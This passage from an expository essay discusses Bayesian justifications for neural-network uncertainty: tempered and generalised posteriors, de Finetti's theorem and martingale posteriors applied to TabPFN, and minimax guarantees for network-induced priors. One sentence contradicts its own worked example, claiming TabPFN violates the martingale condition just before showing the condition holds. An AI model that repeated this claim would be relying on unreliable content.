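where D is any measure of how far q lies from the prior. With the KL divergence, the negative log-likelihood and no restriction on q, the answer is Bayes' rule. If the user allows only Gaussians, it is variational inference, which on this view is a legitimate choice of posterior and no longer an approximation to another one.

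The weak point is the choice of η, because a loss such as squared error doesn't determine the right value, and doubling η roughly halves the variance of q when the data dominate. In practice people often choose η by testing predictions, so the width of the distribution again depends on performance. Theory gives limited guidance even on whether to widen or narrow the distribution. Setting η to 1/T gives a tempered posterior, which Wilson and Izmailov defend as an honest response to the fact that "every model is misspecified". But they acknowledge that theoretical results are easier to get for T above 1, which makes the posterior wider, while neural networks have mostly benefited from T below 1.

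### Beliefs about observations

De Finetti thought degrees of belief should concern things one can observe, such as the next toss of a coin. A weight's true value can't be observed, so nobody could settle a bet on it. He started with predictions for observations and derived the parameters from them.

Beliefs about a sequence of observations are exchangeable if the order of the observations doesn't affect their joint probability. By de Finetti's theorem, anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence must predict as if the observations were generated independently by some unknown distribution, with a prior over that distribution. The prior then follows from beliefs about observations, so nobody has to form opinions about parameters first.

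This gives another way to compute a posterior. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four tosses, and our rule sets the probability of heads on the next toss to (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), or 4/6. We simulate that toss, update the prediction, simulate another, and continue for thousands of tosses, until the share of heads settles near some value. If we repeat the whole simulation many times, these final values have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18, which match the usual posterior for a coin with a uniform prior. Uncertainty about the parameter is thus uncertainty about data we haven't seen. Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker call the result a martingale posterior, and their method also works for prediction rules not derived from a prior.

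The name comes from the condition that the next observation should not change the prediction on average. TabPFN violates this condition. In the example, heads would raise the prediction from 4/6 to 5/7, and tails would lower it to 4/7. Weighted by the predicted probabilities of heads and tails, the average is 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 4/6, the same as the current prediction.

For a network that predicts labels from inputs, the simulation must also generate future inputs, which models like TabPFN don't predict. Fortini and colleagues designed their formula for epistemic variance partly to avoid this. They applied it to TabPFN's predictions of whether 753 people were in paid work, given their family income. The resulting uncertainty bands looked much like those from a textbook Bayesian analysis, although the user didn't have to specify a prior or run a sampler. The predictions still depended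 on TabPFN's own prior.

This approach removes the strangest part of the original argument, the need to have beliefs about weights, but the other difficulties remain in a new form. Exchangeability is an assumption, and it fails for readings from a sensor that drifts. The martingale condition also does not guarantee that a rule is accurate, since a rule that always predicts 0.5 satisfies it.

### Guarantees for the worst case

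Another approach is to work out how large a method's expected error could be if the prior is wrong. Coulson and Wells (2026) study a simple case in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*. A vector θ contains p unknown numbers, and each is observed once, with noise of variance 1. A method's risk is its expected total squared error. Using the observations themselves as the estimates has a risk of p whatever θ is, and no method has a lower worst-case risk. A method whose risk never exceeds p is called minimax.

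The prior for θ is the distribution of the p outputs of a ReLU network with random Gaussian weights at one fixed input. The Bayes estimate then shrinks the observations towards zero. For an infinitely wide network whose outputs have a prior variance of 1, the estimate is half the observations, and its risk is p/4 + |θ|²/4. With ten numbers and |θ|² = 10, about what one would expect under the prior, the risk is 5, compared with 10 for the raw observations. With |θ|² = 100, it is 27.5.

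Finite networks have heavier tails and shrink large observations less, but Coulson and Wells prove that if the weight variances are fixed, the risk still exceeds p once θ is large enough, at any finite depth and width. The deeper the network, the larger θ must be for this to happen.

Coulson and Wells treat the overall variance of the outputs as uncertain too, and give it a heavy-tailed distribution. Large observations are then evidence of a large variance, so the estimate shrinks them only a little. In the example with ten numbers, when the squared observations add up to 110, the new estimate reduces each observation by about 15 per cent instead of half. Coulson and Wells prove that this estimate is minimax for five or more numbers. It is also admissible, which means that no other method does at least as well for every θ and better for some. They extend the result to predictive distributions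 scored by KL divergence.

These guarantees hold whether or not anyone believes the prior, but they cover very little of what people use neural networks for. The problem has a single input and noise of known size, so it can't show whether a network generalises from one input to another. The minimax standard also fits poorly with treating a prior as a belief. Someone who believed the fixed-variance prior in the example would give |θ|² above 100 a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and would see no reason to protect against it.
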